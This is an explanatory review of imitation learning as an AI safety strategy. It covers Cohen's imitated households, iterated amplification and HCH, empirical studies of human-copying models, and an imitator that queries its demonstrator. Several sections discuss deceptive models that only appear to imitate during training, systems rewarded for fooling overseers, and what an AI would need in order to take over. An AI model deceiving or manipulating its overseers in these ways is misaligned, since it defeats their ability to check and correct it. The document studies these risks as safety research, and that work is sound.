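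Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator can't. An adversarial distinguisher can check the finished grid and catch the failure, but it may miss a message hidden in a picture. Retrodiction avoids the hidden-message problem because it has no distinguisher to fool. But a high retrodiction loss may mean that the imitator is incompetent or just that people's answers vary a lot, and usually nobody knows how much of the loss comes from that variation.

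Arbital also raises a computational problem. An imitator might reach an answer through many hidden random steps. Calculating the probability of a particular answer then means adding up all the routes to it, which can take far more computation than producing an answer. Base models avoid this by giving a probability for each token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. But a task that is easy to imitate may still be hard to predict in this way.

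Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016) in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, thought it would be inefficient for an imitator to match people in every respect when only some matter. One of her suggestions is to match a few averages. If a person answers questions with a number, the imitator could predict the mean and variance of the person's answers, then draw a number from a bell curve with those values. A more ambitious version models the person as a noisy reward-seeker, infers the reward from their actions, and runs a similar reward-seeker in their place. Developers could also add two scores together, one for predicting the person's exact actions and one for getting the chosen averages right. If reporting honest probabilities is the best policy under each score separately, it is also the best policy under the sum.

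Leaving out human detail makes imitation easier, but it also weakens the reason for trusting it. Suppose a person always writes 0 or 100, each half the time, and the imitator draws its answers from a bell curve with the same mean (50) and standard deviation (50). About 16% of the imitator's answers will be below 0 and another 16% above 100, so about a third are outside the range of anything she writes. Most of the rest fall between her two answers. jessicat warned that a system may be acting dangerously wherever it does a task differently from a human, and she wanted to see whether imitation by inferred rewards could go wrong in a realistic case.

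Cohen responded to the first page by saying that ordinary supervised learning would do if it approximated ideal reasoning well enough, which he admitted was a non-answer. He found the second page's ideas interesting but said he was abstracting that problem away. The same problem came up again in his argument with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety.

### Whether safe imitators could arrive first

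Cohen's plan works only if the imitated people are ready before somebody builds a dangerous optimizer. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai argued that they wouldn't be. Among the programs that developers might find, AI systems of roughly human ability far outnumber human imitations accurate enough to be safe. Imitations also need more specific and more expensive data. Dai therefore expected the imitations to take more computing power, more research or both.

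Cohen replied that the two problems looked about equally hard. A system trained with rewards has to model the world, including the people in it. An imitator has to model a household, whose behaviour depends on what its members believe about the world. The reward-trained system also has to plan, which takes extra computation.

Dai thought this overlooked how developers would get to general intelligence. They would run a crude search, such as evolution or gradient descent, until it produced an efficient learner. That learner could then work out what people are like by itself, so the search wouldn't need much data about people. But to get an accurate imitator, developers would have to aim the search at human behaviour directly. Cohen answered that Dai was comparing a general learner with a predictor that had already learned about people. A crude search could just as well produce an efficient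 general predictor, which the developers would then train on the household.

Dai next argued that imitators have to use computation on irrelevant detail. A goal-seeking system can model people coarsely when its task allows, but an imitator has to model quirks such as a person's typical errors, or the way a particular image triggers an old memory and affects her next decision. Dai pointed out that reward-trained systems had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did. Cohen thought the games were a special case, because a system can assume that the other players play roughly as it does, so it needs little extra computation to model them. He also expected a slightly inaccurate imitator to get quirks wrong before anything important to the task. And an imitator only has to predict what people do in the situations they are in, whereas a planner has to consider situations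 that never happen. If an operator asks an imitator whether anything looks fishy in a video, for example, it doesn't have to work out how the same people would run a spy agency.

Cohen conceded that reward-trained systems need far less data than imitators for a task like chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he thought that taking over the world requires a good model of how people reason strategically, what would make them suspicious and how to fool them, so a dangerous optimizer has to learn the same difficult things about people as an imitator. This was probably the crux of their disagreement. Dai granted this claim for the sake of argument, though he still thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people well. He added that a safe imitator must also get human values right, whereas a dangerous optimizer only has to know that people have different values and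 would probably oppose it.

Cohen argued that, with equal computing power, the imitator would be ready before the optimizer. The imitator needs time h to learn to predict people, while the optimizer needs h + d, where d is the extra time it takes to learn to take over the world. If the careful team has f times as much computing power as its most reckless rival, it needs only h/f to train the imitator. It may also be able to run many more than f copies, since training usually takes much more computing power than running the finished system.

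Dai's objection amounts to replacing h with a smaller number for the optimizer. Suppose a rough model of people is enough for a takeover and takes time h′ to learn. The imitator is then ready first only if h/f is less than h′ + d, or f is greater than h/(h′ + d). With made-up values of 10 years for h, 2 for h′ and 1 for d, the careful team needs more than 3.3 times its rival's computing power to finish first. Cohen's argument is sound if h′ is close to h, but he gave little reason to think it is, beyond his view of what a takeover requires. Dai also noted that the reckless team could build systems for profitable jobs that don't involve modelling people, and spend the earnings on more computers.

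Dai was sceptical about the plan, but no more than about other approaches to AI safety, and he thought it might be worth pursuing alongside them.

### People with unusual power

Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent if put in charge of the world. The commenter shminux argued that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others, but that individuals and groups who gain power quickly stop caring about everyone else's interests. He expected the imitated people to become a clique hostile to real ones. Dai shared this worry and also asked what the imitated people would do if they realized they were imitations. They might be asked about a childhood that nobody recorded, make up some memories, and later notice that the memories are inconsistent. A real person might panic on noticing this, so an accurate copy might too.

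Cohen judged safety by asking what the real household would do in the same position. He thought that well-adjusted people wouldn't end up killing everyone, however strange their situation became. This is reassuring about an accurate copy, but not about a learner that has to guess how they would behave. Another commenter gave the example of trainers who value authentic experience but never have occasion to show it. Their imitators might fill the universe with people living in virtual reality who don't know that their lives are fake. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger worried instead that optimal planning may be simpler for a learner than human planning.

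Cohen also argued that moderate errors about values shouldn't be fatal. A copy that didn't care about human life at all would be an extremely bad model of a person, so he expected training to rule that out. People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and a fairly good copy would do the same. The operators could control what every copy sees, watch all of them, and reward or punish them using almost no resources. Cohen called this "a dictator's dream", and he thought people had solved the problem of keeping power over a large population before. He admitted that a world with imprisoned simulated people might already be close to a catastrophe, but thought careful design of the training data could avoid that.

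Dai doubted that anyone had solved it robustly, and he thought that holding so much power might corrupt the operators. He was also not convinced they could take control without starting a war they might lose. Cohen's answer seems weakest here, because the plan relies on copying people who are safe in ordinary circumstances but then puts the copies and their operators in circumstances that have often brought out the worst in people.

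### What came first

The first AI systems with broad general ability were language models, which only partly fit either forecast. Dai expected developers to reach general intelligence without needing much data about people, but human text turned out to be the most practical starting point. Cohen was closer to the truth in thinking that learning to predict people and learning about the world are largely the same task. But these models don't copy any chosen person, and developers added reward training without waiting for faithful copies, so Dai was right about the order of development that mattered for Cohen's plan.

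Researchers can now measure how faithful the copies are. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to build a general model of human choices, which they named Centaur. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the choices in the text. This is behaviour cloning with experimental subjects as the demonstrators.

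Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response on people whose data was not used in its training. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged 0.56. Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. It also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on logical reasoning, where its loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

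These tests show the model a person's real earlier choices before it predicts the next one. An imitator in use has to continue from its own choices, so its errors can compound. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur under this condition in three experiments. In a game about choosing between two uncertain options, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. In another, its simulated runs showed the same mix of learning strategies as people's. However, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), an independent evaluation on three tasks, confirms that Centaur predicts well but reports that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from that of people.

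Other critics doubted that Centaur was following the experiments at all. Liu and Ding argued in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) that its fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data may explain part of its success. Some cognitive scientists also objected that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can. This may be the most troubling of these findings for a safety plan that depends on copying people's limits as well as their skills.

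### Copies of particular people

Centaur imitates experimental subjects as a population, and Binz and colleagues say that their data neglects individual differences. Cohen's plan needs copies of chosen people. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is closer to this because it tries to imitate individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, told it to imitate that person, and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

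Given interviews with the participants, the model picked each person's own answer 68.85% of the time, compared with about 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. Given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, it was 71% as accurate. A 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* puts these relative accuracies at 83% with interviews and 74% with demographics, which narrows the gap from 14 points to 9.

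The copies matched people's behaviour less convincingly. In economic games played for real money, copies built from interviews did not have significantly lower error than copies built from demographics alone. Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments on both the people and their copies. The copies showed the same four effects as the people, and neither group showed the fifth. The sizes of the effects in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, but this falls to about 0.75 without the one experiment that had a very large effect. The copies also exaggerated effects, one of which was nine times as large in the copies (2.97 standard deviations) as in the people (0.33).

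In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) criticized the interview study because its data weren't public and outsiders couldn't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. They ran a larger test, with 19 new studies and 164 measured outcomes. Each copy was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the copy's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

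| What the model had seen | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

All those answers barely improved accuracy over demographics, though they did help the model to rank people. Peng and colleagues explain that a model can get better at ranking people without its predictions getting closer to their answers. For example, if two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, a model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. With the full data it might predict 3 and 5, which is still off by one point for each person but puts them in the right order. The correlation was far lower than in the interview study partly because Park and colleagues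 calculated theirs across the questions that one person answered. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting popular answers. Newer language models didn't do much better, and using Centaur as the underlying model made the results worse.

These copies were made from a two-hour interview or a set of questionnaires. A household that spent years at a keyboard would leave far more data, so the figures don't show how good a copy could become. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues chatted with a language model posing as the author, and with either the real author or a friend posing as the author. They picked the model over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the model in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, but the samples are too small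 to establish that the copy was good. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%. The chats were about imaginary emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and lasted ten minutes at most.

The most important result for Cohen's plan may be that the copies behaved more like the default model than like the people they imitated. Peng and colleagues found that a copy's answers differed from those of the same model with no personal information by an average of 0.175 of the scale, and from the person's own answers by 0.252. The copies varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also knew more than people on factual questions, and were more likely to say that others can be trusted. An operator who chose a careful household would therefore get a copy that owed much of its behaviour to the underlying model. The copy might be kinder than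 the household as a result, but the operator could no longer trust it on the basis of the household's good sense.

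## Training a model to imitate a person who is helped by the model

Cohen hoped to do more than the people he copied could by running many fast imitations of them, whereas Christiano wanted to give the demonstrator help from AI. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano noted that many safety researchers had ignored imitation because it seemed limited to human-level performance. He thought this wasn't quite right, because a demonstrator can use AI systems while demonstrating, and together they might do far more than a person alone. He suspected that this approach could make full use of AI's capabilities, but he called that a big open question.

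*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the fullest account of why such help is needed. For some tasks, a person can neither demonstrate the task nor rate the result. Nobody can manage the security of a huge computer network alone, or take in enough of it to judge whether an AI system is managing it well. People could judge economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy did, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that. Developers therefore tend to use a quick substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, which a maximizer can exploit. On Filan's podcast about AI safety research (2021), Christiano said that if an AI system drafted two infrastructure bills, he would find it very hard to tell which was better.

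### The loop

*Iterated amplification* starts with a model M that knows nothing and a person who answers questions. It repeats three steps:

1. The person gets a question and writes smaller questions that would help with it. Copies of M answer these, and the person combines their answers into a final one.
2. Engineers train M to give that final answer directly when it sees the original question.
3. The person goes back to the first step with the improved M.

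The first step is amplification, in which a person works with copies of the model M. Amp(M) stands for this group. The second step is distillation, in which a single fast model learns to reproduce the slower group's output.

For example, suppose a card gives a rule for moving between five numbered chairs. From chair 1 you go to 4, from 4 to 2, from 2 to 5, from 5 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. In the first round M is useless, but the person can answer questions about two or three moves by reading the card, and M learns to answer those. In the second round the person is asked where seven moves lead from chair 1. The person asks M where three moves lead from chair 1, and M answers chair 5. The person then asks where three moves lead from chair 5, and M answers chair 4. The card gives the last move, from 4 to 2, so the answer is chair 2. Once M has learned to answer seven-move questions directly,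 the person can handle fifteen moves as seven plus seven plus one. The person never needs more than three steps to answer a question, and nobody has to supply M with the right answers to the long questions.

Christiano and colleagues stressed that the help doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, M still has something better than itself to learn from. If ability were a single number and distillation lost nothing, 25 rounds of 10% would multiply it almost elevenfold. But distillation usually loses something. If it loses 5% per round, the same 25 rounds multiply ability by only about three, and if it loses 10%, M gets slightly worse each round.

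In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compared this loop to the training of a Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a fast network that suggests moves and a slow search, 1,600 steps long, that uses the suggestions to choose a move. Training teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. Better suggestions make the search stronger, which gives the network a better target. The important difference is that Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero also learns to predict who will win, and the results of real games correct its predictions. In iterated amplification, the only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers, including any value judgements this involves. OpenAI announced the method in October 2018 as a way to build up a training signal for tasks that start without one.

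### HCH

If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, it would answer as the person would with copies of M to help, and so would each of those copies. Christiano called this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In another of Filan's 2021 interviews, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described it as how a person would answer if they could ask sub-questions of copies of themselves, who could do the same with further copies.

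Christiano and colleagues illustrate such a tree with the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. Whoever gets the question about usefulness might ask which passengers each design serves well, how many people it could carry, and how well it would perform in general. The question about performance splits into questions about delays, speeds and waiting times, and the cost of getting people from the station to their door.

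If everyone asks three questions and there are four levels below the top, the person at the top draws on 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 other people. If each of the 121 people works for an hour, the answer takes 121 hours of work, though the person at the top reads only three short replies. A trained M is meant to give roughly the same answer in a single run.

The tree helps only if questions get easier on the way down. If each person passes the question on unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody thinks about the question. A sensible rule is for each person to answer what they can, split what they can't, and report back when they can do neither. Without a rule like this, the definition may allow more than one answer. If everyone repeats what the copy below tells them, any answer satisfies the definition, including one that persuades each reader to repeat it. Christiano accepted that HCH isn't uniquely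 defined in such cases, and he didn't count on a training method to avoid the bad solutions by luck.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small problems. A short hand-written program took the person's place and split each question by a fixed rule. M was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, but tiny by current standards. It received a set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and answered questions about them. The program could look up single facts and always got the correct answer, but it had to ask M anything harder.

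| Problem | What M had to answer | Times the training used the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after up to 64 applications of a rule, as with the chairs | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point in a network to another | 24,000 |
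| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The researchers could use the program so rarely because they trained a second network to predict what it would do, and this predictor helped to produce most of M's training data. They would have used the same method with a real person. Training began on problems with 8 elements and moved up towards 64, with the size increasing whenever M matched at least 85% of its training answers.

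The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which M learns from correct answers to the full questions. M learned all five problems by amplification, at worst modestly more slowly than by supervised learning. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to work out its own training answers. But it needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a paid expert had to supply the examples, that difference would determine whether the training was affordable.

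The shortest-path problem is the most interesting of the five because the program has no reliable method for solving it. The program uses M to suggest which neighbouring point to go to first, compares the suggestion with an alternative that is sometimes a random neighbour, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination by M's estimate. M's early suggestions are useless, but the comparisons improve them a little each round, until M can find short routes that neither it nor the program could find at the start.

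The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without training becoming unstable, which wasn't obvious beforehand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't show that people can break down the questions anyone cares about, and that a short program's behavior is much easier to learn than a person's.

They also pointed out that M doesn't have to work the way the tree does. Only the training answers come from splitting questions, and M may learn a quite different method that deals with a problem as a whole. They saw this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often very inefficient. But it also seems to have a drawback for safety, because a person can check every split in the tree and still know nothing about the method M has learned.

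### Imitating the answer or seeking approval

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, tried to address this gap with a version called *imitative amplification*, which trains M only to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data and computing power, M would become HCH. Every decision in HCH comes from a person, and the developers choose these people and can tell them how to behave. Hubinger therefore hoped that all the goal-seeking in the system would come from people the developers had reason to trust.

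In practice, M might only appear to be imitating. Hubinger worried mainly about a deceptive model, which gives the expected answers during training while pursuing something else. The proposal therefore adds an overseer, a person helped by an earlier version of M, who inspects M each time it gets a new target to imitate. The overseer uses tools that show the network's internal workings and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The overseer is then at least as strong as anything M has learned to copy. M could still be stronger than the overseer if it had found a more compact way to do the same work, and hiding a deception may be easier than detecting it.

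Hubinger proposed looking for myopia, a property that would rule out deception and be easier to verify. A *myopic* model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores what happens afterwards. A model that takes consequences into account might, for example, start giving simpler and less useful answers because they make their reader easier to predict.

Another option is to train M directly to lower the overseer's estimate of how likely M is to cause a catastrophe. This could steer M away from deception before it develops, instead of relying on inspection to catch it afterwards. But it also rewards M for looking safe, and M may become too opaque for the overseer to judge.

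Developers could also train M to produce answers that Amp(M) approves of. This is Christiano's approval-directed agent with an assisted rater. Hubinger showed that the ideal result of this training differs from HCH. It is a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win the approval of the assisted person who rates it. Such a tree might well be more capable than HCH, because people often recognize good ideas that they could never have produced. It might also contain many bad ideas that sound good, and training would directly reward M for fooling the person. The tree would turn back into HCH only if the rater scored each answer by how close it came to what they would have said before reading it.

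Hubinger's argument for safety therefore depends on imitation, but Christiano and colleagues expected to give up imitation in many important applications. They thought developers would probably learn a reward from the assisted person's judgements and train M to maximize it.

### What small errors do to a large tree

A large tree contains many copies, and each one is slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known form of this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which Wei Dai brought up in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*.

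Yudkowsky was impressed by one part of the idea. If you ask a maximizer for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, you can easily test that the program works, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out radio signals. He agreed that an exact copy of a decent programmer would avoid this problem, but he didn't expect anyone to have one.

Yudkowsky argued that the kind of error in the copy matters a great deal. A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points is probably harmless, but one that merely passes for human in conversation could do anything its human judges can't detect. From the second round onwards, the proposal also requires M to imitate a group that already includes imitations, and he asked why the original person's goodness should survive that.

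Errors add up quickly as the questions get longer. In the chair problem, each long question depends on two shorter ones. Suppose M gets 0.1% of the shortest questions wrong, and each further round of imitation adds another 0.1%. If any wrong reply spoils the final answer, the error rate is roughly 0.1% for questions of two or three moves, 0.3% for four to seven, 0.7% for eight to fifteen, and 3.1% for 32 to 63. The 2018 experiment showed a milder form of this pattern. The assisted system was always slightly less accurate at each level than M was at the level below, because it needed several replies to all be correct.

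A tree can guard against wrong answers of this sort by taking a majority vote. If three copies answer the same question and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, in which case voting helps very little.

Rare harmful acts are worse, because one may be enough to cause a disaster. If the 121 people in the transport example are copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something disastrous, the chance that at least one does is about 11%. Christiano raised the same point in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. He thought HCH might need an error bound as small as 1/N, where N is presumably the number of decisions in the tree. With a tighter bound, the imitator has to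 ask the real person for help more often.

Christiano largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties. He agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and didn't intend to depend on it. Instead he hoped that a stronger, amplified overseer with some view of M's internal workings could notice when an action had a hidden purpose. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which M would behave worst. With both, he thought, the imperfect copies would still make plenty of mistakes, but these would make the system less competent, not hostile. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes safety depend mostly on oversight rather than imitation, and he described both parts as hard unsolved problems.

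Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could train the copies safely. He argued that an AI able to imitate a day of human thought faithfully must already be very powerful, so developers would have to trust a dangerous system before they had a way to make it trustworthy. Language models have weakened this objection, since they became useful imitators of human writing while still far from superintelligent. But they don't refute it, because researchers' copies of particular people are not yet close to faithful.

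### Whether thinking splits into short pieces

Yudkowsky's other main objection was about the tree itself. He imagined copies who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such people could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives, when none of them would live long enough to understand calculus. They could carry out the steps of a program that did the inventing, just as a clerk with a rule book could answer letters in Chinese without knowing the language. But then their good intentions wouldn't help, because none of them could tell whether the program was doing something bad.

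Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are. He thought systems go wrong when something inside them is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize for the wrong thing, combine them in a way that increases ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat the process. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether mental work can be split up, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple, concrete tasks.

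Intuitions about this differ widely. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant estimated that ten levels of people, each with a day and ten questions to ask, could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity. That tree contains about 1.1 billion people and three million person-years of work. Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

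Hubinger was unsure whether trees of people can reproduce flashes of insight. If they can't, and hard problems need such flashes, imitative amplification will be safe but too weak to compete. Hubinger added that only the people who supply the training data need to be good at splitting problems, and they can practise.

Christiano and colleagues were more optimistic because organizations of people regularly outperform individuals. They also thought a team of copies has some advantages over a company, since the copies can work one after another and don't have to work in parallel, and they have no careers or office politics. But a company's staff remember their earlier work. An engineer who has worked on a bridge for a year knows things about it that she could never put into a short reply. People in a tree who each see only their own question don't have that kind of knowledge.

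Their paper also presents it as a strength that nobody in the tree has to read everything, which Yudkowsky saw as the danger. Someone asked about the risks in a hundred-page design could, without reading it all, split the question into smaller ones that each depend on a small part of the design, and pass those on. A tree could therefore handle a document that no single person can take in, but nobody in the tree would be well placed to notice that something is wrong with the design as a whole.

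Cohen preferred the flexible management of his imitated households to HCH's fixed tree, and he raised a more practical objection in *Just Imitate Humans?*. He suspected that the real person would end up as a manager, so M would get no further training on lower-level jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read. Christiano and colleagues partly answered this by saying that the training questions must include all the sub-questions that come up, as well as the questions people really want answered. In their experiments, the ordinary training questions already included these sub-questions. For real work, the designers would have to find the right mixture, and Cohen thought HCH's abilities would depend heavily on how well they did it.

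### Whether HCH would be safe even if it worked

In early 2016 Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition anyone had of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, although he saw plenty of problems with it. Five years later he was more pessimistic. Commenting on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), he wrote that "HCH is probably not aligned". He was imagining developers who had a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any computer program will ever stop, which no real computer could provide. He didn't think they would have solved the problem even with the oracle and a faithful simulation of HCH.

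He didn't explain the remark there, but the earlier arguments suggest some reasons. A very large tree could carry out a search that nobody in it intended. Yudkowsky described a search that evolves answers to get the highest ratings from the people in the tree. Because people are easy to manipulate, it might find answers that exploit them. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimization, and that the scheme would then still have the problem it started with. Hubinger mentioned a related worry, that ideas might spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. A persuasive mistake in one reply can convince its reader, who then passes it up the tree.

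Better imitation can't fix this problem. Like Cohen's plan, HCH puts decent people in a situation far from ordinary life, since nobody has ever been one of a billion copies, each answering part of a question.

### What current systems took over

Parts of the scheme are now common practice. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so each step can use the results of earlier ones. This resembles a tree in which the copies work in sequence and read one another's output. Developers also run teams in which one copy of a model divides up a job, gives the pieces to other copies and combines their results. This is very close to step one of the loop, with a model in the person's role.

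Developers of language models also use methods similar to distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, to reason at length, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It then trained smaller models on reasoning that R1 had written. Developers who train a model on the best of its own long attempts are using much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. In both cases, a check outside the model, such as a winning position or a correct answer, determines which attempts were good. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions where no such check exists, such as how to choose between two transport systems, so success in mathematics is little evidence of how well these methods would work on such questions.

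The meaning of "amplification" has shifted in the same direction. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the word for getting better results from weak models when they are run, and draws on earlier work on checking reasoning step by step and having models revise their own answers.

Current systems no longer have a trusted person at every node of the tree. People write the request at the top and may read the answer, but a model chooses the sub-questions and interprets the replies. Christiano and colleagues thought M might eventually choose sub-questions itself, and Hubinger allowed M to take the person's place some of the time, for instance when it was confident. In both designs, however, M would have learned to do this from a particular person's decisions. A current model has not learned it that way, so the original reason for trusting the tree no longer applies.

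A more modest argument starts from a model that developers already have some reason to trust. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to use, treats speeding up such a model, or building a bureaucracy out of its copies, as intuitively safe up to a point, and recommends scaling up in steps. Developers might run the model at twice its normal speed, then five times, and eventually a hundred times, and confirm at each step that it isn't merely pretending to share their aims. This approach can work without a trusted person at every node, but only if the test for pretence still works on the faster system.

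## An imitator that asks for help, with proofs about its safety

Developers need an imitator that rarely departs from its demonstrator and almost never does so disastrously, whether they run one imitated person or a tree of a billion. Cohen designed one with Marcus Hutter, of DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) describes the design and proves theorems about it. The imitator learns while it works. When its most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator disagree, it sometimes makes a *query*, which means that she chooses the action for that step.

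### Why resets matter

Earlier guarantees for imitation, including the one for DAgger, assume that the learner attempts the same task repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues point out that this assumption suits a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not one with a single car. They say it also fails for a sales representative who emails a software company's potential clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a client and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients might need.

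Without resets, separating training from use also makes less sense, because the imitator may drift further and further from the situations in its training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore let training continue indefinitely, with the imitator asking for help less and less often. The demonstrator's choices and the world's responses can involve chance and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

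Cohen and colleagues also wanted to avoid assuming a limit on how bad an outcome can be. With such a limit, raising the chance of the worst outcome from 1% to 2% adds about as much expected harm as raising it from one in a billion to 1%. They think the second change is much more worrying, since people may have very good reasons for keeping an event that rare. They therefore looked for a guarantee that if the demonstrator would almost never cause something, the imitator will almost never cause it either.

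### One step by hand

The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses, each of them a complete policy that the demonstrator might be following. Every hypothesis has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The imitator then works as follows:

1. After each action the demonstrator chooses, it updates the weights by the same multiply-and-rescale rule as the ideal predictor in Cohen's reply to Christiano. It doesn't update on actions it chose itself, because they carry no information about her.
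2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designers choose α, a small number, in advance.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to 1 or less. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator and she chooses the action.

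Suppose the imitator is learning from the commuter and has three hypotheses about what she does at the fork. It queries her once, and she turns left.

| Hypothesis | Left / right | Prior weight | Weight × chance of left | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.643 |
| B | 60% / 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.343 |
| C | 10% / 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

With α at 0.05, A is in the top set because nothing ranks above it. B's share of the combined weight of A and B is 0.343/0.986, or about 0.35, so B is in too. C's share of the total is 0.014, so C is out. The next time the car reaches the fork, the imitator turns left with probability 60%, the lower of A's and B's figures, and right with probability 10%. The remaining 30% is the chance of a query.

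If A is true, the car turns left 60% + 30% × 90% = 87% of the time and right 13% of the time. The commuter turns right 10% of the time, so the car does it 1.3 times as often as she does, which is the maximum possible. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed hers, and queries add θ times hers, so the total is at most 1 + θ times hers, and zero for an action she would never take.

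If C is the truth, this protection fails. The car turns left 63% of the time, but she would do so only 10% of the time. Setting α to 0.01 would have kept C in the top set. The imitator would then have turned left by itself 10% of the time, turned right by itself 10% of the time, and queried her the other 80%. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but increases the number of queries.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

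Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation, she answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian food, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. She answers yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. The imitator has to learn 12 of these probabilities, each with three possible values, so it has 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. The test used α = 10⁻¹⁴.

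Each client wants restaurants to be recommended with certain probabilities, and quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant doesn't have one.

At each step, the first client asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/16, so a run of 32,768 steps has about 12,288 requests. Over 20 runs, the imitator passed an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 requests per run to the demonstrator, or about 4%, and no client quit. Twenty runs are too few to show that failure is very rare. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of losing a client could be as high as about 14% of runs.

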